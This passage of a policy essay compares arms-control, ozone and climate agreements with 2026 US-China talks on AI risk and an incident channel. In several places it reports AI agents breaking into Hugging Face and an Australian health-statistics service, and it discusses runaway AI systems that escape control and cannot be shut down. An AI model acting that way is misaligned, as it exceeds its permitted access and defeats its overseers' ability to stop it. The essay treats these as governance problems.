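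McNamara also reports that critics at Chatham House, a British policy institute, consider the comparison a distraction. AI that runs a power grid or a railway may malfunction badly without threatening human existence, and people thinking about nuclear war may neglect such failures. This is a good reason to have ordinary safety rules as well, but it is weak evidence about whether states would cooperate if AI did threaten everyone.

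Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, takes a position between these in Arab News. He sees some merit in the analogy but thinks that algorithms are much harder to count than warheads, and that the line between peaceful and military uses is much less clear for AI. Kissinger and Allison also point out that nuclear weapons are physical objects, whereas AI is digital and its deployment is hard to observe. These are serious objections to a treaty modelled on START, but they matter less for a hotline or a duty to report accidents, since the 1971 agreement had no inspectors and did not restrict peaceful uses.

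A bigger problem for notification is that governments ran the nuclear programmes, while private companies build most frontier AI, a difference that Sullivan, Kissinger and Allison all stress. A government can report only the accidents it knows about. In July 2026 OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents a week after the attack had ended. A promise by Washington to notify Beijing immediately would achieve little unless American companies had to notify Washington first and monitored their systems well enough to detect accidents.

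Kissinger and Allison also worry that AI moves too fast for lengthy negotiations like those that developed arms control over decades. The nuclear record is slightly more encouraging for small agreements. The two navies needed 18 days of talks, and the hotline took about six months once the Americans had offered it separately. A treaty limiting AI capabilities would have no such precedent for quick negotiation.

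The deepest difference is that an accidental nuclear war requires someone to misread a warning and give an order, while an AI system that had escaped control could do damage without anyone in a rival government making a decision. New information may stop the person from giving the order. A call from Washington to Beijing about an escaped AI system might help China disconnect networks or look for copies, but it wouldn't remove the danger as good evidence of a false alarm does. The 1971 agreement also obliges a state to try to make a lost weapon harmless, but the developers of an AI system that is out of control by definition can't make it harmless.

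Goldsboro isn't a close match either, because an explosion would have harmed mostly Americans. Chernobyl is closer, because the accident directly harmed other countries. But radioactive material decays and doesn't copy itself, and engineers could eventually contain its source. Early notice of a runaway AI system would help only if other countries still had time to protect themselves. For this danger, exchanging methods for keeping weapons secure is a more promising model than the hotline, because it works before anything goes wrong.

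The harm from some AI accidents would still depend on how a rival responded. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese electricity company instead of Hugging Face, the Chinese government would have had to work out whether the United States had attacked it. A government that really had attacked would be tempted to claim it was an accident, so China would want evidence, such as the agents' logs. The nuclear precedent applies rather well to such cases, and the United States could use the AI incident channel that the two countries announced in September 2026 to explain what happened and share the evidence.

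The nuclear powers also had a clearer idea of what they feared. Everyone had seen what happened to Hiroshima. Sullivan points out that a new bomb might be somewhat larger or a new missile somewhat faster, but governments largely understood the technology, whereas experts disagree about how far and how fast AI will develop. Governments were less sure how likely a nuclear accident was. Eisenhower's briefer and Sandia's specialists disagreed about it within the same government, and much of the evidence from Goldsboro stayed secret for half a century. Washington and Moscow could still agree to report accidents because both knew how terrible a war would be, even if they couldn't say how likely it was. Governments would have to agree on AI without a similar shared understanding of what a disaster would look like.

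Governments may also have fewer chances to learn from AI accidents than they had with nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis, and NORAD changed its procedures only after it had launched fighters in response to missiles that didn't exist. Each time, the world survived the mistake and could correct it. Governments can learn in the same way from escaped AI agents that someone manages to shut down, but if nobody can shut a system down, they would have no time to negotiate the agreement that might have prevented it.

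## Biological weapons, fallout, ozone and experiments on shared disasters

A nuclear accident becomes a disaster for both sides mainly if someone misinterprets it. Germs, radioactive dust and some industrial gases can drift back to the country that released them even if nobody misinterprets the release, and governments have agreed on limits for all of these.

Kritski and Almeida (2026) argue in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* that governance often emerges when people perceive an extreme risk, and they cite the 1972 treaty against biological weapons as an example. Fear did contribute to that treaty, but the United States had also decided that it hardly needed the weapons, so the treaty alone can't show how large a part fear played.

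### Why Nixon gave up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would destroy its biological weapons and do only defensive research. Officials had just spent more than six months on the first review of the policy in over 15 years. Nixon said these weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics.

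That reason does not fit the American arsenal well, because the arsenal consisted mostly of anthrax, tularaemia and other diseases that rarely or never pass from one person to another. A change of wind could have blown them back onto American troops, but they were unlikely to start an epidemic that reached the United States. In February 1970 Nixon also gave up toxins, which are poisons made by living things and can't spread from person to person.

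The weapons' limited military usefulness explains the decision better. Germs take days to make anyone ill, and their effect depends on the weather, so a general can't rely on them to stop an advancing army. The United States also had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire reported that Nixon said privately that the country would never use germs and would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. Germ weapons worked in trials over the Pacific in the 1960s, when aircraft sprayed germs that infected monkeys on boats. But the United States had no important task that only these weapons could do.

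Biological weapons were more attractive to countries that couldn't afford nuclear weapons. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who lobbied the administration, argued that American research was pioneering a cheap weapon that weaker states could copy and use to threaten American cities. The United States therefore had a selfish reason to discourage everyone from developing it, though that reason was fear of other countries' weapons and not of an American accident.

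Some historians still find Nixon's motives obscure, even though the National Security Archive has published declassified documents on the decision. He was also under public pressure over chemical and biological weapons, especially after thousands of sheep died near an Army nerve gas test in Utah in 1968. Critics could see his decision as a compromise, since he gave up the weapons with the least military value and kept the herbicides and tear gas that American forces were using in Vietnam.

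Low usefulness also means that a smaller shared danger can persuade a state to give up a weapon. In the invented game from earlier, the shared loss had to exceed 40 to outweigh a lead worth 4. If the lead is worth 0.5, the loss only has to exceed 5. Nixon may have sincerely feared an epidemic, but a mild fear would have been enough reason to give up biological weapons.

### The treaty and the secret Soviet programme

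The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans its members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States accepted this because it had already decided to give up its own biological weapons whether or not the Soviet Union did.

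The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its weapons programme. Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise, employed tens of thousands of people. It worked on smallpox and plague, which are contagious, so its weapons could have spread back to Soviet citizens, a risk that most American biological weapons did not pose to Americans.

In April 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores, killing at least 66 people downwind. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat and continued its biological weapons programme. Russia's President Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence only in 1992.

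This comparison is strong evidence against the idea that a shared danger is enough to produce restraint. The United States gave up its biological weapons, which were less contagious, while the Soviet Union built more contagious ones and continued after an accident killed its own people. Soviet commanders apparently saw a use for them. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, said the commanders intended to deliver smallpox and plague by long-range missile in a total war.

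Alibek also said that he and his colleagues believed the Americans were cheating. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he visited American sites with a Soviet delegation and found that the old weapons plants were no longer in use. He had personal reasons to describe his past work as defensive, and the Soviet leadership may have wanted the weapons anyway. But if many officials shared his belief, the convention failed partly because of a trust dilemma. Each side needed to know that the other had stopped, and the convention gave them no good way to find out.

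Inspections would have been hard even with Soviet consent. The same tanks can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, and a laboratory can destroy its cultures before inspectors arrive. Inspectors of AI data centres would have the same problem.

Defensive research can also endanger the country that does it, so banning a weapon doesn't remove the danger if governments keep the material to study it. In 2001 somebody posted anthrax to American news organisations and politicians, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the culprit was a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, though a panel of scientists later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove it.

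### Fallout and the tests that went underground

Open-air nuclear tests harmed people far away, including citizens of the countries that carried them out. In March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo in the Marshall Islands. According to the United Nations, its fallout contaminated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. A study in St Louis, far from the Nevada test site, later found rising levels of radioactive strontium in children's baby teeth. Tilman Ruff, a physician quoted in Live Science's *How many nuclear bombs have been used?*, says public alarm over the study helped push the United States to sign a test ban.

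Concern about fallout had already helped persuade the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain to stop testing in November 1958, without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States soon followed. Over the next 15 months the two countries carried out some of the largest and most frequent tests in history, although fallout was as harmful as in 1958 and both governments knew more about it.

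In August 1963 the three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had failed to agree to ban all tests, largely because instruments could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, but the Soviet Union offered no more than three. Other countries could detect tests in the atmosphere without inspectors, by collecting and analysing the debris that drifted abroad. The treaty therefore covered the tests that did the most harm to other countries and were easiest to detect.

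It also let the three governments keep testing underground, which they already knew how to do. The table uses totals for 1945 to 1996 from the Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997). None of the three tested in the atmosphere after signing, so all their atmospheric tests belong in the first column. The split of American underground tests between the columns is approximate.

| | Atmospheric and underwater tests before the treaty | After | Underground tests before the treaty | After |
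|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 217 | 0 | About 115 | About 700 |
| Soviet Union | 219 | 0 | 2 | 494 |
| Britain | 21 | 0 | 2 | 22 |

Together they carried out about 32 tests a year before the treaty and about 42 a year from then until September 1992, when Atomic Archive's *Nuclear Testing Chronology* lists the last American test. The treaty removed most of the fallout without slowing the development of new warheads.

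France and China, which were still catching up with the other nuclear powers, refused to sign. Together they exploded nearly 70 more bombs in the atmosphere before France stopped in 1974 and China in 1980. Many underground tests also leaked radioactive material, according to the Arms Control Association, although the treaty banned explosions that spread debris beyond a country's borders.

The test ban is an encouraging precedent for a modest agreement on AI. States might ban the practices most likely to let a system escape, such as testing its hacking skills on an internet-connected network, without limiting its capabilities. But such a ban would protect other countries only if the permitted tests were well contained. OpenAI believed it had isolated the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and software that escapes from a test can do more than leaked radioactive gas can.

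### Why protecting the ozone layer paid

The ozone layer, in the upper atmosphere, absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy ozone, exposing people to more of this light, which causes skin cancer. American consumers halved their purchases of aerosol sprays within a few years, and in 1978 the US government banned most CFC sprays. European governments thought the evidence too weak. Britain, where the chemical company ICI was a major CFC producer, was particularly reluctant to act.

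In 1987 governments meeting in Montreal agreed to halve CFC use by 1998. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, explains American support for this Montreal Protocol mainly by national self-interest. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated what the country would gain, in billions of 1985 dollars:

| | All parties carry out the protocol | The United States carries it out alone |
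|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States | 3,575 | 1,373 |
| Costs to the United States | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefit | 3,554 | 1,352 |

The benefits came mostly from better health. The EPA expected more than five million skin cancer deaths by 2165 if nobody controlled CFCs, and about 200,000 if countries halved their use. Forecasts over almost two centuries are very uncertain, and the EPA may have wanted to make regulation look attractive. But even if it had overstated the benefits fiftyfold, acting alone would still have been worth more than it cost.

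The United States therefore did better by cutting CFCs whatever other countries did, so it was in neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a trust dilemma. A state in the invented game is in the same position when the shared loss is very large. The reason was slightly different for the United States, which gave up very little by cutting CFCs and did not make itself easier for a rival to conquer.

Acting alone, however, would mostly have delayed the damage. The EPA expected the ozone layer to shrink by about 50 per cent by 2100 without controls, 49 per cent if only the United States acted, and 1.2 per cent under the protocol. The United States needed other countries to join, and it estimated that their participation was worth about 2.2 trillion dollars to it.

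The Montreal Protocol's negotiators used both payments and threats to persuade developing countries to join. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had used over 90 per cent of its CFCs. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply and a fund that began with about 400 million dollars. The protocol also restricts trade in the controlled substances with countries outside it, so a chemical company could not simply move to one of those countries and export from there.

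Industry made the decision easier. DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, had called the science speculative in the 1970s, but in 1986 it supported international limits. CFCs were not especially profitable, and the company had a good chance of selling the substitutes. *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, objects that national totals of costs and benefits don't always determine what a government does. The objection is fair, because an industry with a lot to lose may defeat a policy that benefits everyone else. In the ozone case, the national totals and DuPont's interests both favoured a treaty, so it is hard to tell which mattered more.

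The protocol has worked unusually well. Governments strengthened it repeatedly, every country joined, and emissions of the original chemicals fell by more than 95 per cent. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. Measuring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted. Scientists could detect the cheating because CFCs mix into air that anyone can sample. A secret AI project releases no comparable trace, although a large data centre does use a lot of electricity.

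### Why climate agreements have been weaker

Greenhouse gases also harm the countries that emit them, but a country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost and shares the benefit with everyone. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrial countries promised to cut their emissions to about 5 per cent below the 1990 level by 2012. Developing countries promised no cuts, and the agreement had no trade sanctions.

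Sunstein relies heavily on estimates by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. They put the cost to the United States at 325 billion dollars if industrial countries could trade emission permits, and between 91 and 852 billion under other rules. The cost to the whole world was only 217 billion, because Russia and eastern Europe would earn money by selling permits. Russia had promised only not to exceed its 1990 emissions, and its economic collapse had already cut them to 70 per cent of that level. On some of the most influential estimates, the United States would lose more than it gained even if every party complied, and would gain almost nothing by acting alone.

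The Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any such treaty before negotiations ended, and the United States never ratified the final treaty. The United States later joined the 2015 Paris Agreement, which lets each country choose its own target, but has left it twice.

Sunstein's argument depends on what officials believed at the time, not on whether the estimates were right. He thinks a better-designed climate treaty would benefit the world, and clean energy has become much cheaper since he wrote, which makes cutting emissions less of a sacrifice. Daniel Magraw, an environmental lawyer who responded to Sunstein in 2008, objected that he played down important differences between ozone and climate and relied too much on cost-benefit analysis. CFCs did come from a few companies that could replace them, while almost every business used fossil fuels. But this difference mostly supports Sunstein's conclusion,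 because it helps explain why acting on ozone cost so little.

Frontier AI looks more like fossil fuels than CFCs in that many industries want it and nobody has an equally powerful substitute. A government that restricts AI while others don't also gives up much more than the cost of replacing CFCs.

### An experiment with a known danger point

Climate change might cause sudden catastrophes as well as gradual damage, such as an unstoppable collapse of ice sheets once the world warms past a certain point. In *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes*, the economist Scott Barrett (2012) found that countries in his model could easily cooperate to stay below such a threshold if they knew exactly where it was and had enough to gain by avoiding it. Each would know that its own failure to cooperate could trigger the catastrophe for everyone. If they did not know where the threshold was, cooperation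 usually collapsed.

Barrett and his fellow economist Astrid Dannenberg tested this on students in Germany in two experiments, published in 2012 and 2014. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014) reports results for 500 students, who played in 50 groups of ten.

Each player received €11 to spend on poker chips, which represented cuts in emissions. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each of the ten players. If the group bought too few chips, every player lost €15. Players also had €20 that they could not spend on chips, so nobody left owing money.

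Before buying chips, the players proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding. They then chose how many chips to buy without seeing the others' choices. Where the threshold was uncertain, a computerised spinning wheel determined it afterwards.

When the group needs exactly 150 chips, each player can buy 15 and go home with €32.50. If nobody buys any, each gets only €16. A player who expects the others to buy 135 has no reason to stop at 14, because skipping the last chip would save €0.95 (the chip returns €0.05 to its buyer) but lose the player €15. A player who expects the others to buy nothing should also buy nothing, so this is a trust dilemma.

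If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, the group can be completely safe only if everyone buys all 20 chips, which leaves each player with €30. But each expensive chip still costs its buyer €0.95 on balance and now lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth just €0.15 (1% of €15). Uncertainty therefore turns the trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. A player who bought only the cheap chips while everyone else bought all 20 would expect to get €38, but if everyone did this, the group would have just 100 chips, disaster would be certain, and each player would get €20.

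The same calculation gives a dividing line. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a range R chips wide, an extra chip lowers the chance of disaster by 1/R. It is worth buying when

15/R > 0.95, or R < 15.8.

Barrett and Dannenberg therefore predicted that groups would cooperate when the range was 0 or 10 chips wide and fail when it was 20, 30 or 100. They tested each range with ten groups.

| Chips needed to avoid disaster | Groups that avoided disaster | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
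|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98 per cent |
| Between 145 and 155 | 4 of 10 for certain; the other 6 had at least a 30 per cent chance | 80 per cent |
| Between 140 and 160 | None | 55 per cent |
| Between 135 and 165 | None | 46 per cent |
| Between 100 and 200 | None for certain; one had a 7 per cent chance | 18 per cent |

Results changed sharply across the line, although a range of 140 to 160 sounds hardly different from 145 to 155. Players also kept their promises less often as the uncertainty grew. A player could have pledged sincerely and still found it advantageous to break the pledge. Barrett had told Climate Central that countries would need to reduce uncertainty about the threshold almost to zero, but the results for groups with a range of ten chips suggest that a little uncertainty is tolerable.

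The 2012 experiment also included the conditions with thresholds of 150 and of 100 to 200, and the results match those in the table, so they shouldn't count as separate evidence. In other groups, Barrett and Dannenberg made the loss uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20. This made no real difference when players knew the threshold. The average loss was still €15, and even €10 was much more than a player could save by holding back one chip.

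The size of a disaster still matters. Barrett and Dannenberg did not test its effect, because they varied how certain the loss was but kept its average the same. Their formula implies that a large enough loss would restore cooperation even with an uncertain threshold. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, the loss would have to exceed €95, more than six times the loss in the experiment. Knowing the threshold matters so much because each player's last chip then determines whether the whole loss happens, whereas under uncertainty it reduces the risk only slightly.

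*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, which reviews later experiments, reports that even when a threshold is uncertain, players cooperate more than when they face only gradual damage.

### From students to states

The students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment played only one game that counted, for small sums, and could not punish anyone who broke a pledge. States can watch each other for years, use trade restrictions and pay reluctant countries to join. Barrett and Dannenberg cite the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions as the kind of enforcement countries need when fear of crossing the threshold isn't enough. Countries cooperated to protect the ozone layer even though the damage grew gradually and had no agreed danger point, so cooperation doesn't require a known threshold.

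The United States and China might also find it easier to coordinate than ten strangers did. Having fewer players would not change the dividing line of 15.8, though, because that depends only on how much one more chip costs its buyer and how much danger it removes.

In other ways, cooperation was easier in the laboratory than it is between states. All the players had the same money, faced the same loss and knew the exact odds. A student who bought no chips saved a few euros but gained no power over the others, whereas a state that keeps building AI while its rival stops may gain a military lead. A leader who takes that risk may also be out of office or sheltered in a bunker when the disaster comes. The experiments are good evidence that people respond to the incentives Barrett described, but they can't show what a government would do when its survival seems to be at stake.

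The experiments do point to a serious problem for AI, which is that nobody knows how capable a system must become before people can no longer control it. A government deciding whether to allow one more increase in computing power faces a small and disputed increase in danger, much like a student in the experiments deciding whether to buy one more chip. Better tests for dangerous abilities could therefore help governments cooperate, even without new evidence about how bad a disaster would be. If the tests only narrowed the range of possible thresholds from enormous to large, they might change very little.

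### The cases compared

The cases differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of shared harm. The comparison between the American and Soviet biological weapons programs comes closest, and in it, how useful each government thought the weapons were seems to have mattered more than the danger to their owner. The test ban and the Montreal Protocol both held among the great powers that joined, but in each case governments had an acceptable substitute for what was banned and could detect most cheating from abroad. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, a government that still wanted the weapons had no acceptable substitute, and other governments could not detect most cheating from abroad.

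| Case | Did the harm reach the country that caused it? | Was the danger point known? | How valuable was the technology? | Could others see cheating? | What did states agree, and did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Yes, especially from contagious diseases | No | Low to the United States; higher to the Soviet Union | Rarely | A complete ban in 1972; the Soviet Union secretly broke it |
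| Nuclear tests in the atmosphere | Yes | No; each test added harm | High, but underground tests were a substitute | Yes | A partial ban in 1963; its signatories kept it, but France and China went on testing |
| CFCs | Yes | No; harm grew gradually | Moderate, with substitutes on the way | Yes, from air samples | Cuts in 1987 and later a phase-out; it has held well |
| Greenhouse gases | Yes, but unevenly and with a delay | No | Very high | Mostly | Limited cuts in 1997 and voluntary targets in 2015; weak results |
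| Nuclear accidents | Yes, if they started a war | No | Very high, and states kept the weapons | Only partly | Hotlines and notification; the agreements lasted, though reporting was imperfect |
| Autonomous weapons | Mostly not | No | High and probably rising | Rarely | No binding limits by November 2026 |

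## What the United States and China have agreed on advanced AI

In 2026 the United States and China agreed to talk regularly about the risks of advanced AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. These measures resemble the nuclear hotline more than the Montreal Protocol, because neither country has to stop building anything. By late November the two governments had not explained how the channel would work.

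### Beijing and Washington

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that government experts should discuss the risks of advanced AI, and delegations met in Geneva in May 2024, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024). The United States sent technical experts, while China's team included political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion shifted towards politics and trade. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* warns that the two countries could send mismatched delegations again. Biden and Xi also agreed in 2024 that humans must control the decision to fire nuclear weapons, but The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance* reports that little further cooperation followed.

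President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) that the two countries should build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". On 19 May, China's Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the presidents had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the White House had not formally announced the dialogue by then, although Trump and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had informally confirmed it.

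The talks began in September, during a round of trade negotiations. China's Commerce Ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' "economic and trade consultation mechanism" (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threatened national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

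Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Late on the last day, the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its version, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), the next day. Both governments announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and said they had agreed to establish a channel for AI incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), while China said it would be "in November".

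The AI agreement is the seventh of eight items in the Chinese text. The Chinese ministry also said that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also said they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. But China's public summary mentioned neither testing nor human judgment, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out.

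### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. They agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control.

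It is unclear whether this meeting was the exchange due in November. The Korea Times had interpreted the September wording as referring to the leaders' meeting, and two days before that meeting the governments had not announced a separate date for the exchange. By 24 November, neither government seems to have published an account of a separate session or said that the incident channel was working. The presidents discussed AI on schedule, but there is no good evidence that officials held the detailed exchange on testing that Bessent had described.

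Two further results became public only after the American delegation had gone home. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks includes this agreement. The same day Trump told reporters that AI might be "too super" and that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He gave no details or date, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

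Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, which would be their fourth meeting of the year. Neither government seems to have published an AI agenda for the meeting. The United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, Stan reports, so any AI agreement the presidents reach there will probably be bilateral.

### Which measures limit anything

| Measure | How firm it was in late November | Type |
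|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI's risks and benefits | Both governments announced it in writing; talks have begun | Risk reduction |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both agreed in writing to establish it | Risk reduction |
| Military memorandum on crisis communication | China announced it in writing; the militaries still have to conclude it | Risk reduction, not specific to AI |
| Exchange of testing practices | Bessent expected it | Risk reduction |
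| Human involvement in major military actions | Bessent described a spoken agreement | Restraint on use |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump promised them without saying what they were | Too vague to classify |

None of these measures limits how capable an AI system may become or how much computing power a company may use to train one. The one restraint, the agreement on military decisions, covers only how armed forces use AI.

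How much the agreement restrains the two governments depends on what counts as a "major" operation. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that they have not said which operations are major, how much human participation is enough or how anyone would check. An invasion would surely count, but a drone's choice of which truck to hit probably wouldn't. A general could also comply by approving an AI-written plan without much thought. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions. He thinks commanders under pressure may come to rely on the machine unless clear limits reserve certain decisions for people. Patriot crews had already come to rely on their system in this way in 2003.

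### What the incident channel still lacks

Neither government has said which incidents would trigger a warning or what the warning would have to contain, as Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* the day after the summit. They also have not said who would staff the channel.

Experts disagree about the trigger. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger is an AI agent getting into websites or other online systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a runaway cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

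In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. If a model did the same to a Chinese service, Washington would have to warn Beijing under Triolo's trigger but probably not under Chan's. A low threshold would produce many embarrassing messages about minor intrusions, while a high one might delay the warning until after the damage was done.

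Triolo suggests that existing AI safety institutions or new regulators could provide the technical staff. He also thinks each country first needs a rule requiring its main AI companies to report serious incidents to the government.

Deciding what to disclose may be harder still. A useful warning about an escaped agent might describe how it breaks into computers so that the other country can block it, but that country's hackers could learn a new method of attack from the description. Triolo thinks whether the channel survives tense periods will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

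The United States and China also need to agree on what to do after a warning. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack if the two lack a common understanding of how to respond. Xiao Qian, a security scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, had warned of the same mistake in May, according to AI Safety in China's *China, US launch AI dialogue*.

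### Geneva and Shenzhen in the same week

If a shared danger brought the two governments together, one would expect states that oppose rules on autonomous weapons to still accept measures on frontier AI. One would also expect those measures to target accidents, expand after incidents, and survive disputes over other issues.

The United States offers the best comparison between weapons and frontier AI because it was negotiating about both in the same week. It opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons in Geneva while its president discussed AI safety with Xi in Shenzhen. At first sight, this is what the shared-risk explanation would lead us to expect.

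But the American position was much the same in Geneva and Shenzhen. In Geneva, American diplomats were willing to let states compare their weapons practices voluntarily but refused binding law. Bessent made China a similar offer on AI testing, and Trump told the Shenzhen summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts his position with Xi's. The comparison between Geneva and Shenzhen would be much stronger evidence if the United States had accepted a binding limit on frontier AI or had refused to talk about weapons.

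The agreement on military decisions complicates the comparison because it concerns military autonomy, which is close to the subject of the Geneva talks, yet Trump and Xi reportedly reached it in a private meeting. Perhaps the setting and the lack of a binding text mattered more than who would suffer. But who would suffer may still explain the difference, since an AI system that launched a major operation by mistake could draw both countries into a war, while a drone that hit the wrong truck would mostly harm the people near it. The agreement is unwritten and too vague to show which explanation is right.

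Russia adds little to the test. It obstructed the talks in Geneva, but it is outside the US-China dialogue, so nobody knows what it would accept on frontier AI. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that Trump described the United States and China as the only leading players. If he is right, Russia has no frontier project for them to fear, so neither has much to gain from a Russian promise. Russians would still suffer from a loss of control over AI like everyone else.

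Russia did cooperate on preventing nuclear war, a shared danger that it can cause. On 19 November, President Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen in declaring that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and the three agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks. So a government that resists rules on weapons it wants may still accept a mild measure against a disaster it fears. But the declaration doesn't limit Russia's weapons, and Russia might have signed it only because it gave up nothing by doing so.

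### Accidents, incidents and quarrels

Bessent has said the talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. These subjects fit the shared-risk explanation better, because both dangers could reach the country that built the system.

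In the interview in which he described the agreement on military decisions, he also said that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The United States is therefore talking with China about the dangers they share, while competing with it over those that China poses. The main reason for caution is that nobody has defined an "incident". Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that the word could cover deliberate attacks using AI as well as accidents in research. A channel used mostly for complaints about hacking would be weaker support for the explanation.

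Trump and Xi agreed in May to hold a dialogue, two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the agent incidents of the summer can't have started the process. On 21 July, the day after OpenAI traced that attack to its own agents, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported that the two governments were already planning to meet.

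The incidents may still have affected what the two countries agreed. In May they promised to talk, and in September they added a channel suited to this kind of accident. But officials often turn a general promise into something more specific by the next summit, even without an incident in between.

Trump's own change of mind is just as hard to attribute. He called fears of AI a hoax in September and promised joint guardrails in November. The midterm elections in between may have influenced him, as his party did badly and voters from both parties opposed the unchecked growth of data centres. Another possible cause is the growing number of technology outages mentioned by KJZZ, which led him to replace the White House's cyber director.

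The dialogue has survived one serious dispute. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips in data centres outside China. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent's own department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. The rule could hurt China, which the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had estimated would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented foreign data centres by the end of 2027. Allegations of Chinese spying connected with the chip designer Nvidia worsened the dispute.

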